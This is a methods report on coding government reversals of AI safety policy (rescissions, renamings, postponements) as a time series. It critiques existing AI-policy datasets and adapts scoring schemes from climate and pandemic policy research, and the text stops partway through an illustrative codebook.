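# How to code government reversals of AI safety policy as a time series

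## What counts as a policy reversal, and what could it change?

In 2023 and 2024, several governments adopted measures on artificial intelligence, citing safety as one reason. These included instructions to government agencies, new public bodies to test advanced AI models and, in the European Union, a comprehensive statute. Since January 2025, some of the same governments have withdrawn, renamed or delayed what they had adopted. People often call all these changes rollbacks, but they are very different acts. Comparing them or plotting them over time requires coding them, which means sorting them into fixed categories by written rules that a second person could follow. This report tests the method on three cases.

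President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

The United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US Department of Commerce renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

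The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Most duties on "high-risk" AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a further group from 2 August 2027. The EU has since postponed those two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Reversal, rescission, renaming, postponement

A reversal is a government act that withdraws, weakens, renames or delays a measure the government had adopted or announced. "Government" here means the state, so a new administration that undoes its predecessor's order is reversing policy even if it never supported that policy. Announced measures include bills that ministers promised and then dropped. Refusing to adopt something nobody had promised does not count as a reversal.

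The closest term in political science is policy dismantling, which *Policy dismantling at EU level* (Gravey and Jordan) defines, using an earlier formulation, as "the cutting, diminution or removal of existing policy". Reversal is broader and includes changes such as renaming an office. A renaming cuts nothing by itself, but it belongs in the record, if only so that someone can check whether anything else happened at the same time.

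Rescission, which the US order of January 2025 calls "revocation", is the formal withdrawal of a measure. It ends the measure's legal force but not necessarily its effects, because an agency may already have finished the tasks the measure assigned or may have another legal basis for continuing them.

Renaming is a change in the name or stated mission of a body or programme. Ministers often combine a new name with a new budget or new powers, and each of those changes needs a separate check.

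A postponement delays the application date of an adopted duty, which is the day the duty starts to bind. A law can enter into force long before that date. The wording of the duty can stay the same when it is postponed.

### Outputs and outcomes

The series measures policy outputs, which are government decisions such as a law, a budget, a ban or the repeal of a ban. Outcomes are what then happens in the world, such as cleaner air or fewer accidents, and the series does not measure them.

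The main reason to code policies rather than their outcomes comes from environmental research, where scholars for years used pollution figures as a stand-in for policy. Knill, Schulze and Tosun (2011), in *Measuring environmental policy change*, list the problems with this. Emissions respond to recessions, the mix of fuels and shifts between more and less energy-intensive goods, as well as to law. Countries measure emissions differently and change their methods without announcing it. Nobody knows how many years to allow between a rule and its effect. They then coded clean air rules in 24 rich democracies from 1976 to 2003 and compared them with emissions. Some of their models linked more and stricter rules to lower emissions, but not consistently, and they concluded that emissions are a doubtful proxy for what governments do.

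A count of AI incidents would have the same problem, since incidents can rise just because more people use the systems. A series that measures policy outputs can show whether governments asked for less, but not whether anyone became safer or less safe.

### How much regulation, and how strict

Knill and colleagues split policy outputs into density and intensity. Density is the number of policies and instruments in a field. Intensity is how strict the instruments are (the level) and whom or what they cover (the scope).

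Suppose a country limits the sulphur dioxide that power stations may emit. If parliament adds a limit on nitrogen oxides, density rises because the state regulates one more pollutant. If it adds a tax on sulphur dioxide, density also rises, because two instruments now address the same pollutant. If it halves the sulphur dioxide limit, density stays the same and the level of intensity rises. If the limit applied only to large stations and parliament lowers the size threshold, the scope of intensity rises because more companies have to comply. Reversing any of these changes lowers the corresponding measure.

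Density and intensity can also move in opposite directions. Knill and colleagues describe a government that must introduce new legislation under international law and compensates the affected companies by loosening other rules in the same field. Density rises and intensity falls, so a count of laws would make the government appear to be getting tougher.

Their list of what counts as scope includes the persons and subject matter a rule covers and also, importantly for AI, its temporal scope, the period for which it applies. On that reading, a postponement belongs under intensity, because the duty is unchanged on paper but covers less time.

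Scholars do not all define density and intensity the same way. *Policy dismantling and its ripple effects on local policy-making* (*Policy & Politics*, 2025), a summary of research on local childcare programmes, counts the target population as part of density, whereas Knill and colleagues would count it as part of intensity. Anyone who reuses numbers from another dataset should check which definitions its coders followed. The framework is also less tested than its popularity suggests. In *Regulation and its metrics* (2025), a comparison of three ways to measure regulation, Radaelli and Rangoni note that its users have so far worked mainly on environmental and social policy, and they leave open how easily it applies to other fields. AI policy is younger than either field and has far fewer rules to count.

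### Who carries it out

A rule's text can stay the same while the people who enforce it lose their jobs. Christoph Knill and Michael Bauer, another political scientist, revised the framework to account for this. They combined level and scope into "substantial intensity" and added "formal intensity", which Radaelli and Rangoni explain as the capacity to implement and supervise a policy in practice. A plainer name is "implementation capacity", meaning the staff, money, organisation, powers and procedures available to carry out a measure, including procedures that bring affected parties into rulemaking. In the power station example, it is the inspectors, their travel budget, their right to enter the plant and the procedure for reporting a breach.

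Gravey and Jordan cite research by Korte and Jörgens showing that the executive branch in the United States can weaken a policy through budget cuts and political appointments when Congress will not change the law. A policy may also lack administrative capacity before any cuts. Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities*, start from the observation that democracies produce more policies than they can effectively implement, by a margin that differs between countries and sectors. So a coder has to look up how well a measure was staffed before the reversal, rather than assume it had enough staff.

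Most researchers have nonetheless focused on the rules themselves. Carolina Stange Azevedo Moulin criticises this in a conference abstract for the International Public Policy Association (IPPA), and instead examines the structure and culture of Ibama, Brazil's environmental agency, between 2004 and 2020. Researchers have probably neglected capacity partly because it is harder to code. Radaelli and Rangoni concede that assessing it "might not always be unambiguous". A limit in milligrams is already a number, whereas a reorganised agency may have lost capacity, gained it, or kept the same amount.

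### Four ways to dismantle a policy

Bauer and Knill also classified the strategies politicians use to dismantle policy. As Gravey and Jordan describe it, the classification depends on whether politicians actively decide to dismantle a policy and whether they want the public to notice. Combining the two criteria gives four ideal types, which real events only approximate.

- Dismantling by default involves no decision and little publicity. The rule stays still while the world moves, and protection shrinks. Radaelli and Rangoni's example is a social benefit that a government fails to raise with inflation.
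- Dismantling by arena shifting involves a decision that politicians would rather keep quiet. They transfer the whole policy to another level of government, possibly with a different budget.
- Symbolic dismantling is loud. Politicians declare that they will cut, and no corresponding change in the rules follows.
- Active dismantling is loud and real. Politicians cut rules or loosen them, and want the credit.

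Several of these can occur in one policy field. Bernauer and Knill's (2012) study of German waste policy, *When the Dismantling of an Ineffective Policy Becomes Increasingly Costly*, lists three in its subtitle: default, arena shifting and symbolic action.

Bauer and Knill class relabelling as symbolic action, alongside commissioning consultations and evaluation reports. A coder can therefore start by expecting that a new name alone did not change the work of the renamed AI institutes, but needs to check this against each institute's staffing, budget and output.

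The four types are useful concepts but hard to code, because they depend on what politicians intended. Gravey and Jordan faced this problem in their study of EU environmental policy from 1992 to 2016, since the law stays unchanged whether a serious attempt fails or nobody meant the attempt seriously. They therefore placed events on a continuum from symbolic to active, and treated a growing number of concrete initiatives as the sign that politicians were serious. A member state that commissions a report on red tape sits at the symbolic end, and moves towards the active end if it then builds a coalition around the report.

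Their first episode shows how much political talk can differ from changes in law. In 1992 the British government, then chairing the Council of the EU, wanted existing environmental laws cut and asked the European Commission for a list of candidates. The Commission listed 20 proposals for new legislation that it could drop, but no existing laws. The British then made their own list of 37 directives and regulations, but wanted to repeal only one outright, on shellfish waters. Gravey and Jordan found no significant dismantling across the whole period, and they cite work showing that some of the targeted policies became stricter, whereas a dataset built from speeches and press releases would have recorded more than two decades of decline.

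The opposite error is to miss quiet changes. Dismantling by default leaves no act to list as a reversal, so coders will find it only if they check staff numbers or outdated thresholds at regular intervals. Other changes are made through acts that few people read. *Many faces of dismantling* (Pollex and Lenschow, 2019) shows that EU environmental policies can change through non-legislative acts after they have left the legislature. Lenschow and colleagues (2020) likewise urge scholars to look for subtler shifts in implementing measures and patterns of enforcement. For the EU AI Act, that means reading guidelines and implementing acts as well as amendments to the statute.

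### Three entries for each event

There is no standard scale for the size of a policy change. Bandelow, Hornung and Klingner observe that public policy research still lacks definitions of levels of change that hold across its theories. The scheme used here is therefore a choice, and it gives every event three separate entries.

Stringency is how much the rules require, how binding they are and how many actors they cover. It corresponds to substantial intensity, with bindingness added because many AI measures are voluntary. A repeal that ends a duty also lowers density, and the scheme records the loss under stringency because the rules no longer require what the duty did.

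Implementation capacity is Bauer and Knill's formal intensity, as above.

Framing is how a government describes a measure and its purpose, as distinct from what the measure requires. Bauer and Knill do not include it in their measures of outputs. It is still worth coding, despite the risk of adding noise, because a change in wording can prepare the ground for cuts. Gravey and Jordan report Judith Layzer's finding that US conservatives won the battle of ideas over the environment after the 1980s by recasting the issue as one of economic growth and red tape. They also report that the British tried something similar in 1992, with only partial success, by presenting cuts as a matter of subsidiarity (the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do so well enough themselves). A change of framing may therefore come before a change in the rules or lead to nothing, and coding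 it separately lets researchers check later which happened.

Here is how five imaginary acts in the power station example would come out.

| Act | Stringency | Implementation capacity | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament repeals the sulphur dioxide limit | Lower | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The ministry dismisses half the inspectors | Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged |
| The ministry renames the Clean Air Inspectorate the Industrial Standards Office | Unchanged | Unchanged | Away from clean air |
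| Parliament delays a new limit by two years | Lower for two years | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The ministry renames the inspectorate and gives it the right to enter plants unannounced | Unchanged | Higher | Away from clean air |

A newspaper could reasonably call any of the first four acts a rollback, and could easily call the fifth one too if its reporter saw only the new name. If all five are coded as rollbacks, the time series shows five equal steps down. That is wrong for the fifth act, where enforcement got stronger. That coding also treats the third act, which gives a power station owner no reason to change anything, as equal to the first, which lets the owner switch off the filters. It also omits that the fourth act expires by itself.

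The label "rollback" fails because it records that a government moved away from something but not what it moved away from. To tell whether a change is real or verbal, a coder has to compare the framing entry with the entries for stringency and capacity. If only the framing changes, the change is verbal so far. If stringency or capacity falls while the framing stays the same, the change is real but the government has not advertised it. A coder who has recorded only "rollback" cannot make this comparison, and coding more events the same way does not help.

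## Can existing AI-policy datasets show a decline?

Coding every measure by hand is slow, and several organisations already collect AI laws or score national policies. Their data would save a lot of work if it could show that a government requires less than it used to. For that, a dataset has to record repeals and amendments as well as new laws, date them, describe what the measures require, and keep its old versions for comparison. Most existing datasets fall short on at least two of these points, and the best-known count would not decrease even if every AI law were repealed.

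### Counting laws

That count comes from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the number of AI-related bills that G20 countries passed into law between 2016 and 2025, including 25 in the United States, 17 in South Korea, and 10 each in Japan and France. The data come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital policy whose own records may hold more detail, but the AI Index reports only each country's total of enacted laws.

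Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) charts the same figures and explains how they are counted. Automated searches of legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" are followed by AI-based text analysis and manual checks. Each law counts once, however many AI provisions it contains, and pending bills do not count. According to the chart's notes, one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones.

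The total counts laws enacted, so it does not fall when a parliament repeals one. If a country passes six AI laws by 2024, each imposing one duty, it might then repeal three of them with a new law in 2025 and two more with another in 2026. If both repealing laws mention artificial intelligence, both count, and the total rises to eight even though only one of the six duties is still in force.

| Year | Laws passed that year | Duties repealed that year | Cumulative laws passed | Duties remaining |
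|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2025 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 2026 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Each year's cumulative total is the previous total plus the number of laws passed that year. Since that number is never negative, the total cannot fall. In this example, the total is highest in the year when only one duty remains.

Plotting the laws passed each year does not solve this, because a drop only means that parliament passed fewer laws than the year before. A count of laws still in force would be better, and closer to what density means, because it would subtract repeals. It would still miss postponements and amendments that weaken a duty, since the law stays on the books in both cases.

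Existing counts of AI laws include amending acts. For 2024, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists Latvia's amendments to its law on election campaigning and an Austrian act that amends two older statutes. Neither loosened any rules, but an amendment that did would add one to the count. The report also lists a French law on audiovisual regulation that mentions AI as a tool for detecting piracy. The US state figures depend on whether a law's enacted text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Montana's Right to Compute Act, which restricts how far government may regulate the use of computing and AI tools, can therefore count the same as a law that requires companies to test their models.

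Colorado shows how postponing a law could add to a count of AI laws. The state passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then passed another in 2025 that delayed the main compliance dates to mid-2026. Colorado's total in the AI Index rose from 7 laws in the 2025 edition to 11 in the 2026 edition. If the delaying law contains the phrase the Index searches for, it is one of the four added laws.

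Some of the published totals fell between the two editions, which could mislead someone who compares them. The 2025 edition lists 27 laws for the United States and 20 for Russia from 2016 to 2024. The 2026 edition covers one more year but lists 25 and 5, while Japan's total rose from 4 to 10. A total cannot shrink when the period gets longer unless the method changes, and Stanford HAI notes that it did. The yearly figures are not comparable either. The 2025 edition shows 40 laws for 2024 across 116 countries and territories, while the 2026 edition shows 11 for 2025 across only the G20. Stanford HAI keeps its old editions, and Our World in Data keeps dated copies of its charts, but old versions are of little use when the method changed between them.

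The count would also miss all three of this report's cases for simpler reasons. It covers only bills, so it never included Executive Order 14110 and could not fall when the order was rescinded. For the same reason, it would not show the renaming of an institute. The data file behind the Our World in Data chart lists eighteen countries and has no entry for the European Union.

The AI Index does have one series covering the American executive branch, a yearly count of AI-related federal regulations. It shows 59 for 2024 and 58 for 2025, the year Trump rescinded Biden's order and told agencies to clear away barriers to AI development. Agencies may have kept regulating much as before, or some of the 58 regulations may have removed requirements. The count can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it goes up by one whether a rule adds or removes a requirement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index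 Report* says that governments acted on AI in 2025, "but not in the same direction", and these totals don't record direction.

### Archives and inventories

AGORA holds the texts of AI policy documents as well as a list of them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab built it. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes how it works. Each entry is a single document that deals directly with AI, such as a law, regulation or standard. Annotators split large packages, such as the annual US defence authorisation act, into their separate AI sections. They read each document and decide which of 77 codes apply. The codes cover the risks it addresses, the harms it tries to prevent, the methods it uses, the incentives to comply and the sectors concerned.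 A second annotator reviews every document, and in a test on 21 documents separate teams mostly agreed.

The codes record a document's topic but not how strict it is. The evaluation code applies to documents "requiring, encouraging, etc." the systematic evaluation of AI systems, so it would stay the same if a government rewrote a testing duty as a recommendation. New documents are added to a single growing dataset. They can include orders that repeal AI rules, but Arnold and colleagues do not discuss repeals, and the only dates they mention are those on which documents were introduced.

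Researchers could still use AGORA to study framing, for example by plotting the share of new documents each year that carry the code for harm to physical health or safety. They would first need to check its coverage, because 140 of the 168 fully annotated documents in the archive when it opened in July 2024 were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. An early trend may therefore reflect the order in which annotators worked. Staff cuts would not appear unless they were written into a legal text.

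The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps the broadest inventory through its AI Policy Observatory. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) count 89 national profiles in the OECD's AI Policy Navigator. They write that such inventories often record which instruments exist and their status, but not which duties they impose, on whom, or with what legal force. A status field could show that a measure has lapsed, but not whether it had required much.

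### Scores and snapshots

A score can fall, so it is better suited than a count to showing a decline. Several groups have published national scores or comparisons since 2025, but most cover only one point in time.

*The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) divides AI into five components (people and organisations, algorithms, data, computing and energy) and assesses whether a jurisdiction has registration, monitoring and enforcement for each. It compares the EU, China, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US as of 30 June 2024, before any of the reversals covered here. The study could therefore serve as a baseline, but it can't show a decline because it covers only one date.

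*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) compares five jurisdictions on eleven metrics, including enforcement, sanctions and reach. Its American example is Executive Order 14110, which, as the paper notes, Trump had already revoked. The legal-status metric records whether a measure has become law yet, and has no obvious category for one that later lost legal force.

Snapshots form a time series only if someone repeats them under one codebook, the written definitions that tell coders what earns each score. Suppose a country scores 4 in 2024 and 3 in 2026. The government may have weakened a duty, or the evaluators may have made a 4 harder to earn. Scoring the 2024 measures again under the 2026 definitions shows which happened. If they now get a 3, only the definitions changed, but if they get a 4 again, the country did lose a point. This check requires the list of measures as it stood in 2024,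 with their texts, and both versions of the codebook.

The AI Regulation Map comes closest to a running series. Ria's *AI Regulation Map* describes a website that scores 196 countries from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions: regulation status, breadth of policy tools, enforcement, where authority sits, and who takes part. The first three make up a composite index. Ria, a software engineer in Chile, keeps every monthly snapshot in a public file and asks readers for criticism of the method. Unlike the AI Index count, the map scores the content of regulation and keeps past scores.

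The difficulty is the scale, on which a 5 means the global frontier at the time of scoring, as set by the two or three most advanced jurisdictions. Ria warns that a country's score can drop with no change in its laws, because others moved ahead. The reverse could also happen. If the EU, which has a 5 for regulation status, relaxed its rules enough to lower the frontier, other countries could gain points without changing their own. A general retreat from AI regulation, the change one would most want to detect, might then barely show up on the map.

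An AI model, Claude, does the research for the map, and nobody has audited the results. Each month the system re-examines only countries whose records are old or rest on little evidence, so the series can fall well after a government's decision. Claude also relies on the OECD's records where they exist, so agreement between the map and the OECD is not independent confirmation. Ria plans to rebuild two of the dimensions and add the result to the composite index, which would create a break in the index.

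Schwab and colleagues code individual provisions, a finer unit than any of these use, from primary texts in twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. They cover risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They also record legal force, and report that only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Because they record confirmed absence as well, a later snapshot using the same codebook would show which provisions had been repealed. But they don't cover the United States, and their figures describe 30 July 2026, a year and a half after the American rescission. They have deposited versioned snapshots of the data, but the provision records are available only on request.

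### The nearest match

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to what a time series of reversals needs. It scores a dated portfolio, which lists the official measures in force or adopted by a stated day. The rubric has 25 criteria in five categories, including safety standards, institutional capacity and innovation. Evaluators score the parts of each criterion from 1, where a defined search finds no relevant provision, to 5, where the provision is detailed and specifies who does what, and they must cite the text behind each score. When a government changes or withdraws an instrument, or alters an institution's mandate, the evaluators create a new version of the portfolio and keep the old one.

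The framework also marks a provision "not scorable", rather than absent, when evaluators could not establish whether it exists. This distinction matters for coding reversals because a new administration may take documents offline, and a coder who treats a missing page as a missing policy would record a repeal that never happened.

| Source | What a repeal does | What carries a date | Is content scored? | Old versions |
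|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, count of AI laws | Leaves the cumulative total unchanged; the repealing law can add one | Year of passage | No | Kept, but methods differ |
| Arnold and colleagues, AGORA | Can enter as a new document | Each document | Topics only | One growing dataset |
| Ria, AI Regulation Map | Can lower the score once the model finds it | Each monthly snapshot | Yes, relative to the frontier | Kept |
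| Schwab and colleagues | Would turn a provision into an absence | Each snapshot | Coded by provision and legal force | Kept |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | Triggers a new portfolio version | Each measure and each cutoff | Yes, 1 to 5 | Kept by rule |

Above all, the framework lacks data. Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet applied it to complete portfolios. Their worked example covers only legal force, on which the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI law would each get a 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework a 2. They also have not tested whether different evaluators reach the same scores.

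The overall total can also hide a reversal. By default, each category carries a fifth of the weight, and safety standards is one of five criteria in its category, so it carries a twenty-fifth. If a government abolished all its safety standards and the criterion fell from 5 to 1, the total would drop by only 0.16, and a rise from 1 to 5 on innovation, which carries the same weight, would cancel the drop. Prabhakar and colleagues recognize this problem and require evaluators to report the categories separately. Plots of the categories or individual criteria are therefore better for finding reversals than plots of the total.

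The scores could still miss two kinds of reversal. A postponed duty could keep its score, because the portfolio includes measures that a government has adopted even if they do not apply yet, and none of the five scoring levels mentions an application date. A change of name alone would also go unrecorded, because the rubric gives credit for what a provision does regardless of the terms it uses, which is sensible for measuring stringency. None of the datasets and frameworks described here codes loosening as such. At best, a researcher could infer it by comparing two versions.

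A team could make that comparison without waiting for future editions. Repealed laws and orders usually remain in official records, so the team could use the same rubric to score both the current American portfolio and the one in place on 19 January 2025, the day before Trump took office. Staffing would be harder to reconstruct because agencies overwrite their web pages and rarely publish a list of who has left.

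## How is a policy change turned into a score?

Since none of the existing datasets codes loosening as such, someone has to read the measures and score the changes by hand. This takes five steps. The coder decides which measures belong in the field, splits each one into provisions, records whether each change tightens or loosens the requirements, gives the change a weight, and adds up the results. Researchers who study clean air, climate and pandemic policy have tested methods for doing this. A codebook for AI safety reversals can borrow from these methods, though none fits without changes.

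### What belongs in the field

The coder has to list the measures before looking at what happened to them. A coder who starts from news reports of rollbacks will collect events that nearly all lower the score, and the series will decline because of how the coder searched. The list therefore also has to include measures that governments left alone or strengthened.

For their study of clean air rules, Knill and colleagues fixed a list of 20 policy targets in advance: six air quality standards for pollutants such as ozone and lead, twelve kinds of emissions from vehicles, power plants and other stationary sources, and limits on lead in petrol and sulphur in diesel. They then searched 24 countries for every instrument that addressed one of these targets, and sorted the instruments into twelve types, from legal limits and bans to taxes, subsidies and voluntary agreements. The OECD's *The Climate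 Actions and Policies Measurement Framework* (2025) also uses a fixed list, with 130 policy variables grouped into 56 policies, and covers 50 countries from 1990 to 2023. A fixed list treats all countries alike and stops a coder from adding a measure because it made headlines, but it leaves out any kind of rule that nobody foresaw.

In *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output* (2015), Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert instead tried to collect every national climate instrument in one sector, energy production, for Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom from 1998 to 2010. They argued that a preselected set of instruments can bias the result, because instruments interact and a country's effort lies in its whole portfolio. They started from two international databases, checked the entries against legal documents and government reports, and added what was missing, ending up with 175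 instruments. Sewerin's *Comparative Climate Politics* includes the manuscript with the full coding rules.

Their approach suits AI better because the field has no agreed list of targets yet, but it still needs a rule for which measures to include. The illustrative codebook used here includes a measure if the government named the safety of AI systems as one of the measure's purposes when adopting or announcing it. The measure stays on the list if a later government drops the word "safety". Otherwise an institute renamed this way would drop out of the data just when there was a change to code. A later measure also belongs if it requires something that a listed measure required, whatever purpose its drafters give.

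### Splitting a measure into provisions

One executive order can contain a duty on companies, a dozen instructions to agencies and a request for a report. If a later administration withdraws the order but keeps half the instructions, a coder who treats the order as one unit cannot record the half that was kept.

Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed a "grammar" of institutions, described by Radaelli and Rangoni, in which a complete rule has five parts: whom it applies to; whether it permits, obliges or forbids; which action or outcome it concerns; when and where it applies; and what happens to someone who breaks it. A coder can count each pairing of one addressee with one action as a provision. So "Developers must test their models and report the results to the ministry" contains two provisions, because a government could drop the reporting and keep the testing.

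Even with such a rule, two careful people can split a text differently. Radaelli and Rangoni studied the EU's rules for credit rating agencies, the firms that assess how likely borrowers are to repay. They could not settle whether new requirements on corporate governance formed a separate instrument or belonged to an existing one against conflicts of interest. They note that the answer affects how much the number of instruments grew but not necessarily whether it grew. The choice therefore matters less for a coder who records only directions than for one who adds up sizes, because a coder who splits finely will find bigger reversals than one who doesn't. The best protection is to split the old and new versions of a measure by the same written rule.

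Software could do the splitting much faster. The RegData project counts words that create obligations, such as "shall" and "must". Radaelli and Rangoni consider this less simplistic than counting pages, because a single sentence can impose a strict ban. But the count can mislead when coding reversals, because an order that tells agencies to withdraw their rules can contain as many instances of "shall" as the order that created those rules. In *Rules as policy data*, Hurka, Knill and Steinebach (2024) tested whether features of a legal text that software can measure could replace hand coding. They examined more than 100 EU acts on the environment and climate and found no systematic link between the structure of the texts and the substance of the policies. In AI safety, only a few dozen measures matter, so it is feasible to read them all by hand.

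### Recording the direction

Once a coder has the provisions, the direction of change is usually the easiest thing to establish. Knill and colleagues coded little more than direction, and their method is the simplest of the three. They counted every change in density or intensity as one event, either an expansion or a dismantling, whether it concerned a target, an instrument or the settings of an instrument. The score for a period is the number of expansions minus the number of dismantlings, so a country with nine expansions and two dismantlings gets plus 7.

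The curves this method produced for the 24 countries rose throughout the period. Dismantling was the exception. Changes to the settings of instruments were more frequent than the addition or removal of targets and instruments, and they became more common towards the end of the period. If AI policy develops in the same way, a growing share of changes will be to measures that remain in force, and a list of repealed laws will miss them.

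Knill and colleagues also plotted expansions and dismantlings as separate lines next to the net figure. This is worth copying because a government that adds six duties and removes six others gets a net score of zero, the same as one that did nothing all year.

Coders score the direction of a change against what the rules required immediately before it, not by whether the change was a good idea. Repealing a duty gets a minus whether the duty served no purpose or prevented accidents. Some well-known measures of regulation do build in a judgement. The "regulatory quality" indicator by Kaufmann and colleagues, as Radaelli and Rangoni describe it, draws on how common "market-unfriendly" policies are and how burdensome people perceive regulation to be, so a repeal can count as an improvement. People disagree about whether repealing AI safety measures is an improvement, but a coder who thinks Biden's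 order was a mistake and one who thinks revoking it was a mistake should be able to enter the same sign.

### Deciding how much a change weighs

Knill and colleagues decided against measuring the exact size of each change because sizes are hard to compare between instruments. Nobody can say, for example, how many euros of tax equal a given cut in an emission limit. The same number also means different things in different countries, because some governments write a separate standard for each industry while others write one for all.

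These are good reasons not to measure size, but they leave a one percent loosening of a limit counting as much as loosening it by half. The second difficulty also partly remains, because a government that relaxes ten industry standards could record ten dismantlings, while one that relaxes a single general standard records one. Such distortions may partly cancel out in a dataset that spans 24 countries and almost three decades, but AI safety has so few reversals that one badly weighted event can determine the shape of the curve.

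Schaffrin and colleagues' Index of Climate Policy Activity weighs policies by giving every instrument a score between 0 and 1 on each of six features, which they call intensity measures.

| Intensity measure | How an instrument scores |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Its target as a share of a benchmark: an 80 percent cut in emissions from 1990 levels, or fully renewable energy, by 2050 |
| Scope | More for covering companies and households, supply and demand, and more energy sources |
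| Integration | 0.5 if it belongs to a package or refers to other instruments, 1 if the package includes a framework policy |
| Budget | Its cost relative to public spending on energy, or the burden it imposes relative to value-added tax |
| Implementation | 0.5 for a single responsible body, 0.5 for fixed rules with sanctions |
| Monitoring | 0.5 for a monitoring procedure, 0.5 for a monitor independent of the implementing body |

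An instrument's score is the mean of its scores on six features, leaving out any that do not apply, and a country's score for a year is the sum over all its instruments. The voluntary British emissions trading scheme of 2002 got 0.31 for scope because it covered only industry and energy efficiency. Austria's green electricity law got the maximum of 1 for monitoring because an agency independent of the executive did the checking. The national total changes when a government enacts or abolishes an instrument or changes one of its features. If Austria had given the monitoring of that law to the ministry that implements it, the monitoring score would have dropped by 0.5 and the law's score by about 0.08, assuming all six features applied.

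The extra work changed the result in Sewerin's version of the study. By a plain count of instruments, the UK was ahead of Germany. On the index, the two have been about equal since 2002 because the average German instrument scored higher. Weighting instruments only by their emission targets made all three countries look alike, which contradicted expert ratings. The index also correlated more closely with emission cuts (0.34) than the simpler measures did (0.15 to 0.21). With only three countries and one sector, this is modest evidence that the index is the right one, but good evidence that the choice of scoring method can change a ranking.

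The index's mean is a drawback for coding reversals because it combines what the rules demand with the capacity to carry them out, which this report keeps apart. Objectives and scope describe the demands, while budget, implementation and monitoring mostly concern capacity. A government that narrows a duty could therefore end up with the same lower score as one that abolishes the independent monitor. The rule for features that do not apply can also raise the score when a policy is weakened. Suppose an instrument scores 0.8 on four features and 0.2 on budget, so that its mean is 0.68. If the government scraps the budget and the coder concludes that budget no longer applies, the mean rises to 0.8.

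The Oxford Covid-19 Government Response Tracker used a quicker method. Its coders placed each policy on a short scale of described levels. The tracker's *Codebook version 3.7* (2022) lists 21 indicators, most of them on ordinal scales of strictness, which rank the levels without measuring how far apart they are. On a simple scale of this kind, 0 might mean no measure, 1 a recommendation and 2 an order, but an order isn't necessarily twice as strict as a recommendation.

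The tracker's *Interpretation guide* tells coders to enter the strictest policy in force and to use a separate flag if it covers only some areas or sectors. Every change also gets a note and an archived link to the source. Anyone coding AI reversals should do the same. The tracker's *Calculation and presentation of the Stringency Index* (2020) defines the headline figure as the average of nine sub-indices, each running from 0 to 100. Completely removing any one kind of restriction can therefore lower the index by at most 100 divided by 9, or about 11 points.

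The ordinal scales are quick to apply, and a second coder can check an entry by comparing the policy with the description of the level. But averaging them assumes that the steps on each scale are equal and that the nine restrictions matter equally. Because the score reflects only the strictest policy, a government with both a binding AI testing law and a voluntary testing programme can cancel the programme without changing its score.

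### Grading how binding a rule is

All three recipes come from fields in which most important measures are laws. AI safety measures range from statutes to handshake agreements, so the codebook also needs to grade how binding each measure is. International lawyers have the same problem, and in 2000 Abbott and colleagues proposed grading international agreements on three dimensions, which Radaelli and Rangoni set out in detail.

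Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. An unconditional duty ranks highest, such as the rule in the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations that the archives of a diplomatic mission are inviolable. Treaties with reservations or escape clauses rank next, followed by promises to "endeavour" to do something, then recommendations. Expressly non-binding texts rank lowest, such as the 1992 principles on forests, whose official title begins with "Non-Legally Binding".

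Precision is how little room a rule leaves for interpretation. The most precise rules are worded so that it is clear how they apply in nearly every case, and the least precise are so vague that nobody could tell whether someone had complied.

Delegation is the authority of third parties to interpret and enforce the rules, settle disputes and make further rules. It ranges from courts with general jurisdiction that make binding decisions, at the high end, to political bargaining alone.

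Radaelli and Rangoni apply the three grades to the rules for credit rating agencies. Before the financial crisis, these firms followed a voluntary code from 2004 with general advice on avoiding conflicts of interest. The EU's 2009 regulation and its later amendments required them to register, banned specific practices such as advising the companies they rate, and let a European supervisor fine them, subject to review by the EU's court. These changes raised all three grades. A coder of reversals can use the same scale to record decreases, such as when a duty becomes a recommendation, "annually" becomes "when appropriate", or an outside supervisor loses its authority.

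There is no set formula for combining the three grades. Radaelli and Rangoni report that scholars have classified the same arrangements, including the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, as more or less legalised depending on which dimension they weighted most and how they measured it. One proposed fix is to make obligation a necessary condition, so that an arrangement without it does not count as legalised, however precise it is. The codebook below follows this proposal and grades by obligation first. The OECD's *IFCMA Climate Policy Database* also records the level of legal obligation for each instrument, but calls it "intensity", a word that Knill and colleagues use for strictness and coverage.

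### An illustrative codebook

The codebook gives each provision a stringency weight according to whom it binds and how firmly.

| Provision | Weight |
|---|---|
| Binding duty on companies | 1 |
| Standing duty on a government agency | 0.5 |
| Voluntary arrangement | 0.25 |
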